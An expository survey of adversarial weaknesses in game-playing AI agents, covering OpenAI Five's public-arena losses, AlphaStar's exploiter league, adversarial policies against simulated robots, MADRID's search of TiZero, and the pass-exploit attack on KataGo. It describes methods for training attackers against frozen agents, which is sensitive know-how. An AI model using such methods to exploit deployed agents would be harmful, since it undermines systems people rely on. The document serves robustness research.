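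Five did predict its 36-minute loss. The audience had deliberately picked a bad combination of heroes for it. OpenAI (2018) reports that before play began, Five estimated its chance of winning at 2.9%. The estimate rose to 17% at one point, and then Five lost. It had assessed the position correctly but had no good moves.

The two losses later that month came at The International. OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018) reports that Five had a good chance of winning for the first 20 to 35 minutes of both games. A third party had chosen the heroes. Five had learned the game with an invulnerable courier for each hero, and the constant supply of healing items they delivered let its heroes keep attacking. Shortly before the event, the rules changed to allow only the normal single courier, which opponents can kill, and Five had only about six days of training with it. OpenAI didn't blame this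 change for the losses and thought the agent needed more training, bug fixes and fewer hand-written rules.

Berner and colleagues describe an aggressive style early in training that also fits the August results. The agent prioritized large group fights over gathering resources. If it took an early lead, it often won in under 20 minutes, but it could not recover if it fell behind or its opponents avoided fighting. The agent may have played this way partly because it favored quick rewards. It may also have done so because its self-play opponents were copies of itself that also took group fights.

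The agent also had weaknesses outside the late game in 2018. PC Gamer's *How the OpenAI Five tore apart a team of Dota 2 pros* describes a moment when a human player blocked a hero's path with Fissure, a spell that raises a wall of rock, and the hero stood still and waited to die. Human players also escaped several times by turning invisible, and the agent placed its wards, items that reveal part of the map, where they were of little use.

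The agent improved greatly over the next eight months, which OpenAI (2019) attributes mainly to an eightfold increase in the computing power used for training. The final version won 99.9% of its games against the version that had played at The International, although these games used the newer rules, which favoured the final version. By October 2018 the agent was winning games of 48 and 49 minutes against professionals, so prolonging the game was no longer enough to beat it.

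### OG's unorthodox plan

OG, which had won The International in 2018, played Five in front of an audience on 13 April 2019 and tried to play in ways the agent would not expect. According to WIN.gg's *OpenAI Five dominate reigning Dota 2 champions OG, threaten humanity*, OG believed that Five was weak against early ambushes and dealt badly with randomness. The team chose an unusual line-up for the first game. One player used Riki, a hero who can become invisible, in the middle lane, where he is not normally played. Another used the hero Viper to cut creep waves, which means killing the enemy creeps before they reach the front.

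The plan worked at first. About five minutes into the game, OG quickly killed several of Five's heroes, and the network's estimate of its chances fell. Five then pursued group fights and won most of them, often with heroes that had almost no health left. At around 18 minutes, it killed three of OG's heroes in a row and estimated its chance of winning at 95%. It won that game in 38 minutes and the second, in which OG played more conventionally, in 21.

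OG's failure shows that being unusual does little to make a plan work. Other players soon showed that invisible heroes and creep cutting were sound ideas, but OG had not tested them together against this opponent and was still willing to be drawn into fights. The match was also very short. OG's captain, N0tail, said in a comment quoted by Irpan that his team would certainly win one game out of five and would win very reliably if it could play fifty. Irpan predicted that once the public could play, someone would find a trick different enough from the agent's training to beat it.

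### Four days of public play

OpenAI gave the public that chance from 18 to 21 April 2019, in an event called OpenAI Five Arena. OpenAI said it wanted to learn how far people could exploit the agent or beat it reliably. It had switched off the agent's learning, as WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* notes, so every team played the same version. Players exchanged ideas in online forums and could repeat anything that worked.

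Berner and colleagues count 7,257 competitive games between OpenAI Five and 3,193 teams. OpenAI Five won 99.4% of them and lost 42, to 29 different teams. Press reports differ on how many teams won. Player.One gives 22, while WIN.gg appears to have assumed that each of the 42 losses was to a different team.

The 99.4% win rate includes 3,140 games that people abandoned, often when they were losing and sometimes as soon as they saw which heroes each side had. Five never left a game, so OpenAI counted all of these as wins. Without them, Five won 4,075 games and lost 42, a win rate of about 99.0%. GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* reports the 4,075 wins but gives the 99.4% rate. The 99.0% rate probably understates Five's strength a little, because Five would have won most of the abandoned games.

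People found it hard to win even once. According to GamesBeat, Five first lost after 459 games, slightly more than six hours after the Arena opened. Alpha Red, a professional team from Thailand, won that game in about 45 minutes. Only three teams had won by the end of the first 1,000 games. The other 26 winning teams emerged over more than 6,000 further games, so the rate of new winners rose only from about three per thousand games to about four. Shared advice does not seem to have made the agent easy to beat.

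The winners were also very good players. GamesBeat reports that 115 people won at least one competitive game and that their average solo rating was 6,500. OpenAI placed a rating of 5,000 at about the 95th percentile. Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, told GamesBeat that nobody had found the kind of easily executed exploit that works against bots with hand-written rules.

Five's 99% win rate in the Arena is weak evidence of how often it would win at Dota 2 as people normally play it, because the game was restricted. Five could play only 17 of the 117 heroes, so its developers could calculate its chances for all 4.9 million possible pairings of two teams. With every hero available, there would be about 2 × 10^16 pairings, and players would have had many more unfamiliar combinations to try. OpenAI had also removed the items that let one player control several units, which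 might have helped people to threaten several lanes together.

### Ten wins in a row

One team won ten consecutive games against Five. According to Player.One, the team's leader was a player called ainodehna. ONE Esports reports that the team used a method players call split-pushing, spreading its heroes across the map and attacking buildings in lanes where Five was weak. Whenever Five's heroes gathered to fight, the team avoided them and attacked elsewhere.

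Five could still have won by ignoring these attacks and marching its whole team into the human base. The players prevented this by cutting creep waves. Dota 2 protects buildings from surprise attacks by making them much harder to damage when the attacking side has no creeps nearby, so Five's heroes struggled to destroy anything when they arrived without creeps. Five kept its advantage in large fights but had few chances to use it to damage buildings.

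Invisibility made the method safer because a player could attack a building, then turn invisible and escape when Five's heroes approached. The players also bought items that increased their damage to buildings. Once they had cleared the defences around Five's Ancient, they attacked it, and Five was too slow to defend it.

A team could have beaten Five once by luck, but ten wins in a row are very unlikely to be luck. GamesBeat reports that teams with at least one win won 24% of their games overall. A team with a 24% chance of winning each game would win ten out of ten games about once in 1.6 million attempts. Even if all 3,193 teams had been that strong and each had played ten games, the chance that any of them would win all ten would be about 0.2%. To have even a 5% chance of winning ten in a row, a team must win about 74% of its games.

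The players were presumably better than most, and we can't tell from the streak how much they owed to skill and how much to strategy. Still, the team used the same strategy throughout and beat an agent that had beaten the world champions about six days earlier. The strategy won repeatedly against a frozen agent, although it required expert players.

### Short-sighted or unprepared

Split-pushing might seem like the kind of slow plan that an agent with a short horizon would miss. The players gave up fights and accepted small losses for many minutes so that they could eventually destroy the base. Five had some habits that favoured immediate gains. It used abilities and items more readily than people, who tend to save them for a better opportunity, and it paid gold early in the game to revive dead heroes at once. Player.One reports that Brockman found this unsurprising and said that AI generally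 favours short-term gains.

Berner and colleagues describe a related problem during training. Their agents came to prefer moving as a group of five down one lane and fighting whoever they met. This earned more reward in the short term but less in the long term, because the team lost the resources of the other lanes. The developers responded by randomly assigning heroes to lanes in training and penalising them for leaving, although a later test showed that this had made little difference. An agent that strongly preferred group fights would be vulnerable to opponents who refused to fight.

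Five's horizon is a poor explanation for the rest of the defeat, given how Five was rewarded. Each team's rewards counted against the other, so Five lost reward as soon as its opponents damaged a tower. Two-thirds of a tower's value counted gradually as the tower lost health. Losing one of the innermost towers in a lane took a total of 4.5 points from each hero, compared with 1 point for the hero's own death. Tower rewards shrank to about 13% of their initial value after 40 minutes, but rewards for kills and gold shrank equally. An agent that looked only one minute ahead would therefore still have had good reason to defend its towers.

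The failure to protect the Ancient is even harder to attribute to the horizon, because defeat was seconds away once the players were attacking it. The final Five had a horizon of 14 minutes, and the penalty for losing the game did not shrink with time. Even the shortest horizon used in its training, 60 seconds, would have given that penalty almost its full weight.

Unfamiliarity explains this more easily. Five trained only against versions of itself, which probably also tended to fight in groups, even though the developers varied the heroes, items and starting conditions. It may rarely have had to defend its Ancient against invisible heroes who had avoided fighting all game. Berner and colleagues don't report how often split-pushing occurred in self-play, so this is an inference.

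Hand-written rules may also have contributed. Opponents need particular items to reveal an invisible hero, and these rules, rather than Five's network, decided which items to buy. Brockman, quoted by ONE Esports, called the scripted parts a clear weakness that more training would not change, but he said the agent could still learn to handle invisibility.

Gaps in training were therefore probably the main cause of the ten losses, though the horizon may have contributed by making the agent prefer to fight. OpenAI could have settled the matter by training one copy of Five against opponents that split-pushed, with its horizon unchanged, and another with a longer horizon against its usual opponents. Berner and colleagues report no such test, and OpenAI retired Five from competition after the Arena. In the same period, DeepMind was training its StarCraft II agent against opponents designed to expose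 its weaknesses, which is much closer to changing Five's opponents than to lengthening its horizon.

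## AlphaStar and training against exploiters in StarCraft II

DeepMind trained its agent AlphaStar against other agents whose only purpose was to find its weaknesses. AlphaStar plays StarCraft II, a video game in which two players each build a base, gather resources and raise an army. Players choose among three races, Protoss, Terran and Zerg, each with different units and buildings. Players see only the parts of the map near their own units, and a player who loses all their buildings loses the game. A typical game takes about ten minutes, though some last an hour.

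Like OpenAI Five, AlphaStar plays without search, so any short-sightedness must come from its training.

### MaNa's win in January 2019

In December 2018 AlphaStar played five games against each of two professionals, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, and won all ten. Every game was Protoss against Protoss, although TLO normally plays Zerg. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) announced the results on 24 January 2019. MaNa beat a new version in a live game the same day.

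MaNa loaded Immortals, which are powerful ground units, into a flying transport called a warp prism and dropped them in AlphaStar's base. AlphaStar's army, mostly units called Stalkers, turned back to defend. MaNa picked up the Immortals and flew away, then returned when the army set out again. AlphaStar responded the same way each time. Meanwhile, MaNa scouted carefully and built a large force of Immortals, which overpowered the Stalkers.

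The drops' contribution is uncertain. A contributor to the forum thread *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration* (2019) reports that MaNa said they did not win him the game. They may only have delayed AlphaStar's attack until he had the stronger army.

Each retreat made some sense, since the Immortals would have done serious damage to an undefended base, but AlphaStar should have left a few units at home instead of bringing the army back every time. Its network keeps a memory of the game so far, so it had information about the earlier drops. But its parameters stay fixed during a game, so it could use that information only if training had taught it to respond differently to repeated drops. Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, points out that an agent meets only the tactics its training opponents use. Outsiders can't tell whether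 any of those opponents had learned this kind of harassment.

The January version was also handicapped by having to move a camera, as people do, and could examine only about one screen of the map at a time. The December agents had received full information about every visible unit on the map at once. Korzekwa thought the January version seemed less able to handle events on opposite sides of the map and less likely to split its army, as defending against the drops required. It had also trained for only seven days, about half as long as the agents that beat MaNa in December. The agents that beat TLO had trained for about as long as the January version, and they lost 94% of their training games against the agents that later beat MaNa.

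Korzekwa suspects that the camera and the short training explain most of the defeat. But DeepMind rated its camera version almost as strong as one without it. That rating came from games within AlphaStar's own training pool, so it would not reveal a weakness that no agent in the pool exploited. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) later reported that the camera lowered the win rate of an agent that only imitated human players from 96% to 87% against a strong built-in bot. This is a moderate drop, though the camera may matter more against a professional who attacks in two places at once.

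The ten wins in December are also weaker evidence of sound strategy than they look. The professionals faced a different agent in each game, so they had no chance to repeat a trick against the same one. AlphaStar also controlled its units very quickly, which can win battles that began with a poor strategic decision. In every game it won against MaNa, it peaked at nearly 500 actions a minute or more during combat. Korzekwa found that professionals playing each other usually peaked at 200 to 350.

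Being able to act faster may even have weakened AlphaStar's strategy. When Vinyals and colleagues doubled the later version's limit on actions, its rating in a test fell from 1,540 to 1,411. They suggest that the faster agent spent more of its training refining how it moved units and less learning varied strategies.

### How the league chooses opponents

The version that Vinyals and colleagues describe plays all three races, always uses the camera and can take at most 22 distinct actions in five seconds. In training, every agent started as a copy of a network that had learned to imitate people by predicting their actions in 971,000 recorded games.

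The human games supplied strategies that an agent would struggle to discover alone. For example, an agent that has learned to fight well with ground units will lose more often when it first tries building aircraft, because it hasn't learned to use them, and training will steer it back to ground units. To preserve a wider range of strategies, the developers sometimes rewarded the main agents for following a plan taken from a human game. They also penalised agents whose choices diverged from those of the imitation network.

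The agents then played one another. Each received a reward of 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, with no discounting.

Opponents came from a league that contained the current agents and frozen copies of earlier ones. An older method called fictitious self-play avoids the circles of ordinary self-play by choosing opponents at random among all past versions, but it wastes many games on those that the agent already beats almost every time. Vinyals and colleagues gave difficult opponents more games by choosing each one with a probability proportional to

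(1 − x)^p

Here x is the agent's win rate against that opponent, and p controls how strongly selection favours difficult opponents. An opponent that always loses to the agent is never selected.

Suppose an agent's league has 900 players, and the agent wins 95% of its games against 899 of them but only 10% against the last. Choosing opponents uniformly at random would give the difficult opponent one game in 900. With p set to 2, its weight is 0.81 and each of the others has 0.0025, so it gets about 26% of the games. The agent must then improve its worst results as well as its average, which brings training closer to reducing exploitability.

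The league had three types of agent, which differed mainly in their opponents:

- Main agents were the ones that DeepMind intended to use against people. They played 35% of their games against current main agents and 50% against all past players, weighted by difficulty. The other 15% went to past main exploiters and to earlier main agents that they could no longer beat.
- Main exploiters trained to beat the current main agents. An exploiter that won fewer than 20% of its games could practise against earlier versions of them. Once it beat all three main agents in more than 70% of games, or ran out of time, a frozen copy joined the league. The exploiter then went back to the imitation network's parameters and started looking for another weakness.
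- League exploiters played against all past players to find strategies that nobody in the league could beat. They joined the league under similar conditions, but had only a 25% chance of being reset.

The league had one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters for each race. They trained for 44 days and added almost 900 frozen players to the league.

A main exploiter closely resembles an adversarial policy, since it may win with a strategy that would fail against any other opponent. But its victim, the main agent, keeps learning. If the main agent loses to a frozen copy of an exploiter, it will keep playing against that copy until it learns to win.

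### What the exploiters added

Vinyals and colleagues tested the league's components in shorter training runs, with Protoss against Protoss on a single map. They rated the main agents against a fixed set of test opponents. They also compared whole leagues by relative population performance (higher is better), which is the expected result when each league uses its least exploitable mixture of players.

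| League | Main agents' rating | Relative population performance |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
| With both types of exploiter | 1,824 | 62% |

The exploiters made the main agents stronger and the league harder to exploit. Another test showed that an agent's rating can conceal a weakness against particular opponents. An agent trained by plain self-play reached a rating of 1,519, close to the 1,540 of one that also played difficult past versions. But its win rate against whichever past version gave it the most trouble averaged only 46%, compared with 71% for the other agent. Plain self-play had left it much more likely to lose to a version it had once been able to beat.

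In the full training run, the main exploiters became less successful over time. The main agents also improved against 17 strategies that DeepMind had kept out of their training, such as an early attack with flying units. This is better evidence of general robustness than success against the exploiters, which the main agents had trained against. But the 17 strategies were human ones, played by agents that DeepMind had trained to follow them. These agents did not search a finished AlphaStar for its particular mistakes, as a determined person could.

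The league also contained about three million rock-paper-scissors cycles that involved at least one exploiter, but only about 200 among main agents alone. In each cycle, every player beat the next in at least 70% of games. These counts fit the spinning-top theory, in which most cycles occur among weaker strategies, but they do not show that the main agents were safe from strategies outside the league.

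### Anonymous games on the public ladder

DeepMind then entered AlphaStar on the European ladder, the online system that matches StarCraft II players of similar skill. The final version played 30 games with each race. It won 25 as Protoss (rated 6,275), 18 as Terran (6,048) and 18 as Zerg (5,835). These ratings placed it above 99.8% of ranked players.

But AlphaStar was still not superhuman. TLO's rating at the time was about 6,336, higher than AlphaStar's rating with any race. A top professional could therefore beat AlphaStar without finding a special weakness.

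AlphaStar played on anonymous accounts, so its opponents did not know they were facing it. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that these games do not directly measure how easily people could exploit the agent through repeated play. OpenAI Five had faced repeated play when its developers opened it to the public for four days. AlphaStar's 61 wins in 90 games give little indication of how it would have done against opponents who knew its identity and shared what worked.

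Some players identified accounts they believed belonged to AlphaStar, though DeepMind did not confirm them. Korzekwa describes a win over one of these accounts by Lowko, a Dutch player and commentator ranked in the top 2%. Near the end of the game, his opponent lifted its buildings off the ground although it had clearly lost, and dropped workers into his base to attack his army. The replay showed that it had never used control groups, the keyboard shortcuts skilled players use to select their units.

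In other recorded games, the suspected AlphaStar accounts trapped their own units with buildings, or crowded an army into a dangerous passage to reach a cleverly placed enemy. They also kept using tactics that weren't working. Korzekwa considers these mistakes similar to the one that MaNa exploited. The mistakes are weak evidence of a reliable way to win, because the games came from players who already suspected an AI, and the matchmaking gave those players little chance to try the same trick again. DeepMind also tested versions from three stages of training, so the final version may not have made all of these mistakes.

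Discounting future rewards cannot explain the weaknesses that remained after league training, because the reward had no discount. The agent may still have learned poorly how an early choice affects a result thousands of actions later. The argument is less certain for MaNa's win, because he faced a preliminary version for which DeepMind gives no discount factor.

### A fresh attacker in Street Fighter

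League training is one of several population-based methods, which train an agent against a collection of policies instead of only the current opponent. Another method, policy-space response oracles (PSRO), calculates an equilibrium mixture of the policies found so far, trains a new policy to beat that mixture, adds it to the collection and repeats.

In rock-paper-scissors, PSRO might start with rock and add paper. The equilibrium between those two is always to play paper, so PSRO next adds scissors. With all three available, the equilibrium is to play each a third of the time. No new policy can beat that mixture, so training stops, whereas ordinary self-play would return to rock and repeat the cycle.

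The guarantee depends on finding the best reply at every step, which is much harder in a video game. Zihan Ding tests how well these methods work in practice in his Princeton doctoral thesis of May 2026, *Reinforcement Learning*. The experiments, which he and three co-authors first published in 2024, used the fighting game Street Fighter II, with both players controlling the character Ryu. The agents received images of the screen and could perform Ryu's special moves with a single action.

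The team trained agents by five methods. League training, PSRO and fictitious self-play used populations of past policies. In the other two methods, a pair of agents learned against each other, either at the same speed or with one learning much more slowly. For comparison, the team kept an agent that had trained only against the game's built-in opponent.

They then froze the highest-rated agent from each method and trained a new attacker against it until the attacker stopped improving. An unexploitable policy would hold any attacker to about half the games. The attackers won far more:

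| Victim's training | Attacker's win rate against left-side victim | Attacker's win rate against right-side victim |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in opponent only | 99% | 99% |
| Two agents, equal speeds | 96% | 91% |
| Two agents, different speeds | 96% | 90% |
| Fictitious self-play | 100% | 95% |
| PSRO | 97% | 88% |
| League training | 94% | 94% |

Most of the two-player methods produced agents that were slightly harder to beat than the one trained only against the built-in opponent, but results varied by up to five percentage points between repeated runs. Training populations of agents gave no clear advantage over training two agents together. League training used about 14 times as many training steps as the equal-speed pair and reached much higher ratings (1,682 and 1,503 on the two sides, compared with 1,082 and 1,164), but an attacker beat league-trained agents about as often.

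These results do not transfer directly to AlphaStar. The fighting agents had no human games to learn from and trained on one server with eight graphics processors, while DeepMind used 32 specialised chips for each of its 12 agents. The fighting agents were also much weaker relative to people. On the right-hand side, even the best league agent was rated below the game's built-in opponent. The experiment shows that league training at this scale can raise an agent's rating without making it hard to exploit, but a larger league might do better.

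*Reinforcement Learning* reports that human testers also beat the agents fairly consistently by staying in a defensive posture and using well-timed low kicks, although the agents showed some robustness, for example by defending when a person attacked. The testers' method needed good timing but no long deception. There are no win rates for these games, so the comparison with the trained attackers is rough.

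## Trained attackers in simulated wrestling and football

The Street Fighter researchers froze an agent and trained a new attacker to beat it. That approach goes back to *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019), which applied it to contests between simulated robots. Some of the attackers never stood up and just writhed on the ground, yet victims that could run and kick fell over or played badly against them. Gleave and colleagues also tested whether chaotic behaviour is enough to win, using opponents that moved at random or not at all.

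### Training against a fixed opponent

When two agents learn together, each faces an opponent that keeps changing. A frozen victim always follows the same policy, so the attacker can treat it as part of the environment, like the floor or gravity. Suppose a function T gives the next state of the game from the current state s and both players' actions. The attacker's version of the game is then

T_α(s, a_α) = T(s, a_α, a_v)

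Here a_α is the attacker's action and a_v is the victim's, drawn from the victim's fixed policy. Since only a_α is left to choose, the contest becomes a single-player problem that standard algorithms can handle.

Gleave and colleagues trained the attacker with PPO, the algorithm behind OpenAI's Dota 2 agents. The attacker received a positive reward for winning and a negative one for losing or drawing. It had no access to the victim's parameters but could play against the victim without limit. Training took 20 million time steps, or about eight hours on four processor cores. The victims had trained for 680 million to 1.36 billion steps.

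The attacker's discount factor was 0.99, so a reward 300 steps away counted for only about 5% of its full value. Training therefore did little to reward long deceptions.

OpenAI researchers had trained the victims through self-play against randomly chosen older versions of their opponents. Each robot observes its own joints and the positions of its opponent's joints. There were four contests:

- In You Shall Not Pass, a runner wins by reaching a finish line and a blocker wins by stopping it.
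- Kick and Defend is a football penalty. The kicker wins by scoring, and otherwise the goalkeeper wins if it has stayed near the goal.
- In Sumo Humans, two humanoid robots meet in a round arena, and a robot wins if it is still standing after the other has fallen.
- Sumo Ants has the same rules, but the robots have four legs.

### Writhing, random motion and lying still

In You Shall Not Pass, an ordinary blocker from self-play won 47% of its games against the runner, while the trained attacker won 86%. The attacker dropped to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell without being touched. A blocker that moved its joints at random and one that exerted no force each won less than 1% of the time.

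The runner got past opponents that moved at random or went limp, even though they were also very unlike the opponents it had trained against. The attacker won because training had selected movements that disrupted this particular runner. Gleave and colleagues conclude that most victims cope well with ordinary kinds of unfamiliar behavior, and that unfamiliarity alone does not explain the attackers' success.

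This refines the idea that agents lose because they misjudge unfamiliar situations. Most unfamiliar situations seem harmless to the agent, so an opponent has to find one of the few that are not. This may explain why an early magic wand worked against OpenAI's one-on-one Dota 2 bot but a rush of couriers did not.

The other contests gave less clear results. In Kick and Defend, random and motionless goalkeepers won between 30% and 50% of games, presumably because the kicker often missed on its own. The trained attacker did better than these and ordinary goalkeepers.

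The attacker in Sumo Humans loses if it falls, so it learned to kneel in the centre of the arena. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it. The attacker won only 62% and 45% of games against two other victims, less than the best ordinary opponents. It also benefited from a rule change, because Gleave and colleagues counted a fall before any contact as a loss for the robot that fell, whereas the original game counted it as a draw.

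The attack did badly in Sumo Ants. Gleave and colleagues suggest that a victim is easier to attack when its opponent controls more of what it observes. The victim's network receives 24 numbers for the joint positions of a humanoid opponent, compared with 15 for an ant. But the ant's four legs also make it harder to topple, so the comparison doesn't isolate this cause.

Gleave (2020) points out in *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning* that the attackers don't look like difficult opponents to people, and that a weakness like the one behind the writhing attack would be hard to find by hand. The results are much better evidence that a long automated search for the right odd behaviour works than that improvised chaos does.

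### Hiding the attacker from the victim

To find out how the attackers won, Gleave and colleagues ran the same games with a masked victim. They replaced its reading of the opponent's position with a constant value, typical of the start of a game, and left its network unchanged. In You Shall Not Pass, masking had opposite effects against the two kinds of blocker:

| Blocker | Wins against the normal runner | Wins against the masked runner |
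|---|---|---|
| Ordinary blocker from self-play | 47% | 78% |
| Trained attacker | 86% | About 1% |

When the runner couldn't tell where its opponent was, it did worse against an ordinary blocker, as expected, but won 99% of its games against the attacker. The attacker's body was not much of an obstacle, so its wins against the normal runner must have come from the effect of its position on the runner's network. The trend was similar but weaker in the other contests.

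The masked runner's wins are also good evidence that a short planning horizon did not cause the normal runner's losses. Both runners had the same parameters and had learned from the same discounted rewards, so the masked runner was no better at planning ahead, yet removing one misleading input was enough to make it win.

The results are also non-transitive, because which runner does better depends on which blocker it faces. Gleave finds this surprising because these games seem to depend simply on skill, and professional footballers and sumo wrestlers reliably beat amateurs.

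### Unusual activity in the victim's network

Gleave and colleagues also examined the victims' activations, the numbers that a network's internal layers produce as it processes an observation. They recorded activations over 20,000 time steps against an ordinary opponent and fitted a statistical model to them. They could then use the model to estimate how likely new activations were in normal play.

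The trained attackers produced the least likely activations. Ordinary opponents that the model had not been fitted to usually produced almost normal activations, but in Sumo Humans their activations were as unlikely as those produced by an opponent moving at random.

These measurements confirm that the attackers push a victim's network into states it seldom reaches in normal play. But random motion produced activations only slightly more likely than those the attackers produced, and it almost never won in three of the four contests. Unusual activations are therefore a poor predictor of whether the victim will lose. The analysis does not identify which unusual states make a runner fall.

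### Retraining the victims

The obvious fix is to train the victim against its attacker. When Gleave and colleagues did this in You Shall Not Pass, the attacker's win rate fell from more than 85% to about 10%. A runner trained only against the attacker lost its skill against an ordinary blocker, so they trained another runner against a random mixture of the two. It kept most of its skill against the ordinary blocker, which won 57% of the time, up from just under half.

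They then froze the retrained runners and repeated the attack. The new attackers won at least as often as the first one had, and they could also beat the original runner, but they used a different method, lying on the ground and tripping the runner. Gleave considers this a meaningful improvement because its opponent's position alone no longer made the runner collapse. The improvement is limited, since a determined attacker could still beat the runner just as often.

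Gleave and colleagues suggest continually adding new opponents to the training pool, much as DeepMind did with AlphaStar's exploiters. They did not test whether repeated rounds of this training would eventually remove every weakness an attacker could find.

*Keep on Going* (2025), a paper on humanoid robot movement, describes one way such training can fail. If the attacker's reward is the opposite of the victim's, the attacker may stop improving, and the victim then becomes robust only to weak attacks. The paper proposes giving the attacker a separate reward for making the victim fail.

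Safe RL Team's *Adversarial Agents in multi-agent reinforcement learning* repeats the attack in the same four contests with newer software, and notes that success depends on the contest. In *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025) extended the attack by training bystanders that take no part in the victims' task. On four maps for small StarCraft II battles, the bystanders reduced the victims' win rates by 87% to 96%. In a driving simulator, the reductions were 80% on a highway and 40% at an intersection. Existing defences did not stop the attack, although Peng and colleagues tested them in only a few experiments.

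These results do not show that a superhuman agent would have the same weakness. The wrestling and football robots were the best available for their contests, but Gleave and colleagues did not compare them with people. The later attack on KataGo by Wang and colleagues is a more direct test.

### Searching for situations in which a football agent errs

Researchers can also search for game situations that an agent handles badly, rather than train an opponent against it. In *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity*, Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues (2024) used a method called MADRID to search for such situations for TiZero, an agent that plays a video-game version of football with eleven players a side. TiZero had trained for 45 days, mostly through self-play, and beat earlier agents by a large margin.

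MADRID searches for starting positions from which a weaker policy does better than TiZero. The weaker policies are 48 versions of TiZero saved during its training and three bots that come with the game. MADRID divides the pitch into 160 cells and, for each of the 51 policies, stores one starting position with the ball in each cell. In each round, it picks a stored position, shifts the players and the ball slightly at random, and plays from the new position. It keeps the new position if it reveals a larger error than the position already stored in that cell.

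The size of the error is called regret, which MADRID estimates as

regret = V(R, Z) − V(Z, Z)

Z is TiZero, R is the weaker policy, and V is the first-named team's average result against the second. A goal for that team counts 1, a goal against it counts −1, and play stops after the first goal. If the weaker policy always scores against TiZero from some position, and neither side scores when TiZero plays itself from there, TiZero's regret at that position is 1. Comparing TiZero with a perfect player instead would give a regret at least as high.

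Average regret was slightly below zero from random starting positions, because TiZero was stronger than all 51 policies. After 5,000 rounds of search, a weaker policy did better than TiZero in about 90% of the stored positions. The weaker policies scored against it about 70% of the time. These figures may be a little high, because MADRID keeps the largest errors it finds and estimates each one from only four attempts.

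Samvelyan and colleagues describe eleven kinds of error in TiZero's play. TiZero passed to players who were clearly offside and sometimes shot into its own goal for no apparent reason. In one position, its player ran back and forth without attacking. In another, nearly the whole team ran back to defend while the ball was near the opponents' goal, leaving one attacker without support.

TiZero's constant sprinting caused several errors. It missed easy chances because it shot at a sprint, while weaker policies slowed down first and scored more often. It also defended badly against opponents who moved slowly with the ball. In one example, three defenders tried to block one slow attacker instead of tackling, and the attacker walked past them and scored.

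MADRID could find only mistakes that mattered almost at once, because each test lasted at most 128 steps, about 4% of a 3,000-step match. It would have missed a slow plan that beat TiZero over half a match. A short horizon in TiZero is also unlikely to have caused the errors MADRID did find, because a bad pass or an own goal does harm within seconds. Most of the policies that avoided these errors were earlier versions of TiZero, so it may have lost some skills it once had, as Timbers and colleagues suspect of their AlphaZero.

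MADRID can also place the players anywhere on the field, whereas a real opponent would have to create a bad position for TiZero during play. TiZero's weakness against opponents that move slowly with the ball may be the easiest to exploit, because an opponent can do this whenever it has possession. Samvelyan and colleagues showed this weakness only in short episodes and did not test whether a team that always moved slowly would beat TiZero over a full match.

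## The attack that beats KataGo at Go

KataGo is an open-source Go program that beats the best human players in ordinary games. In 2022, researchers trained an attacking program that beat it almost every time, although the attacker played like a beginner. One of the researchers then studied the attacker's games and learned to beat KataGo on his own.

Unlike OpenAI Five and AlphaStar, KataGo searches ahead before every move. Researchers could therefore give it more search and see whether it stopped losing.

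### Capture, territory and passing

Two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a grid, normally 19 by 19. Stones of the same colour that are connected along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills an enemy group's last liberty captures the group and removes its stones. A group that encloses two separate empty points is usually safe for good, because the opponent would have to fill both at once.

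A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game. Under the rules used in these experiments, players score a point for each of their stones on the board and for each empty intersection in an area bordered only by their stones. White gets 6.5 extra points because Black moves first. Human players usually agree at the end which stones could not escape capture if play continued. They call these stones dead and remove them before counting.

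David Wu released KataGo in 2019. Like AlphaZero, it combines a neural network with tree search and learns from self-play. Training the version that Wang and colleagues attacked took the equivalent of at least 15,881 days on one V100 graphics processor. Without search, it plays at about the level of a top-100 European player. The team estimates that it overtakes the best human players at around 128 visits a move. At 512 visits, it would be more than 600 rating points above the world's top player, enough to win about 97% of games.

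These estimates come from long chains of games between programs. They start from ELF OpenGo, an earlier program that won all 20 of its games against four leading professionals.

### Training the attacker

As in the wrestling experiments, the team froze the victim and rewarded an attacker for beating it. The attacker learned only from its own moves, because copying KataGo's moves would have taught it to play like KataGo.

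The attacker also used search, which the team had to modify. In ordinary self-play, a program can predict its opponent's replies from its own policy because the opponent is a copy of itself. KataGo played very differently from the attacker, so whenever the attacker's search reached a position with KataGo to move, it drew the reply from KataGo's network. This requires running the network on any chosen position, which anyone can do with an open-source program, but it doesn't require access to the network's parameters.

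The prediction is exact only when KataGo plays without search. To predict a searching KataGo exactly, the attacker would have to run KataGo's full search at every position where it predicts KataGo's move, which would multiply the attacker's compute by KataGo's number of visits. The team did this only in some small tests.

The attacker began with random parameters and would have lost every game against the finished KataGo, so the team first trained it against an early version from KataGo's published training history. Once the attacker was winning more than half its games, the team replaced that version with a later one. When the attacker could beat the final network playing without search, the team let KataGo search with 2 visits a move, then 4, and so on up to 131,072.

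Training the strongest attacker took about 2,223 GPU-days, or 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. Most of this was spent running KataGo's search in the later stages of training, and the attacker played less than 2% as many training games as KataGo had. The attacker's network is also far smaller than KataGo's and uses about a fiftieth of the computation per position. An earlier version of the attacker, trained with 7.6% of KataGo's computing power, won 94% of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits.

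### Winning by a pass

The first attack the training produced took much less computing power, 0.13% of KataGo's, and exploited the end of the game. The attacker takes one corner, leaves the rest of the board to KataGo and scatters a few stones there. It then passes, KataGo passes too, and the game ends.

A human referee would remove the scattered stones as dead and give KataGo an enormous win. The computer rules leave them on the board because they could still survive if KataGo failed to respond. KataGo therefore scores nothing for the empty areas they border, while the attacker scores its whole corner.

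KataGo without search passed and lost in 247 of 250 test games. After its final move, it estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5% and its winning margin at about 135 points, but it lost by about 86 points.

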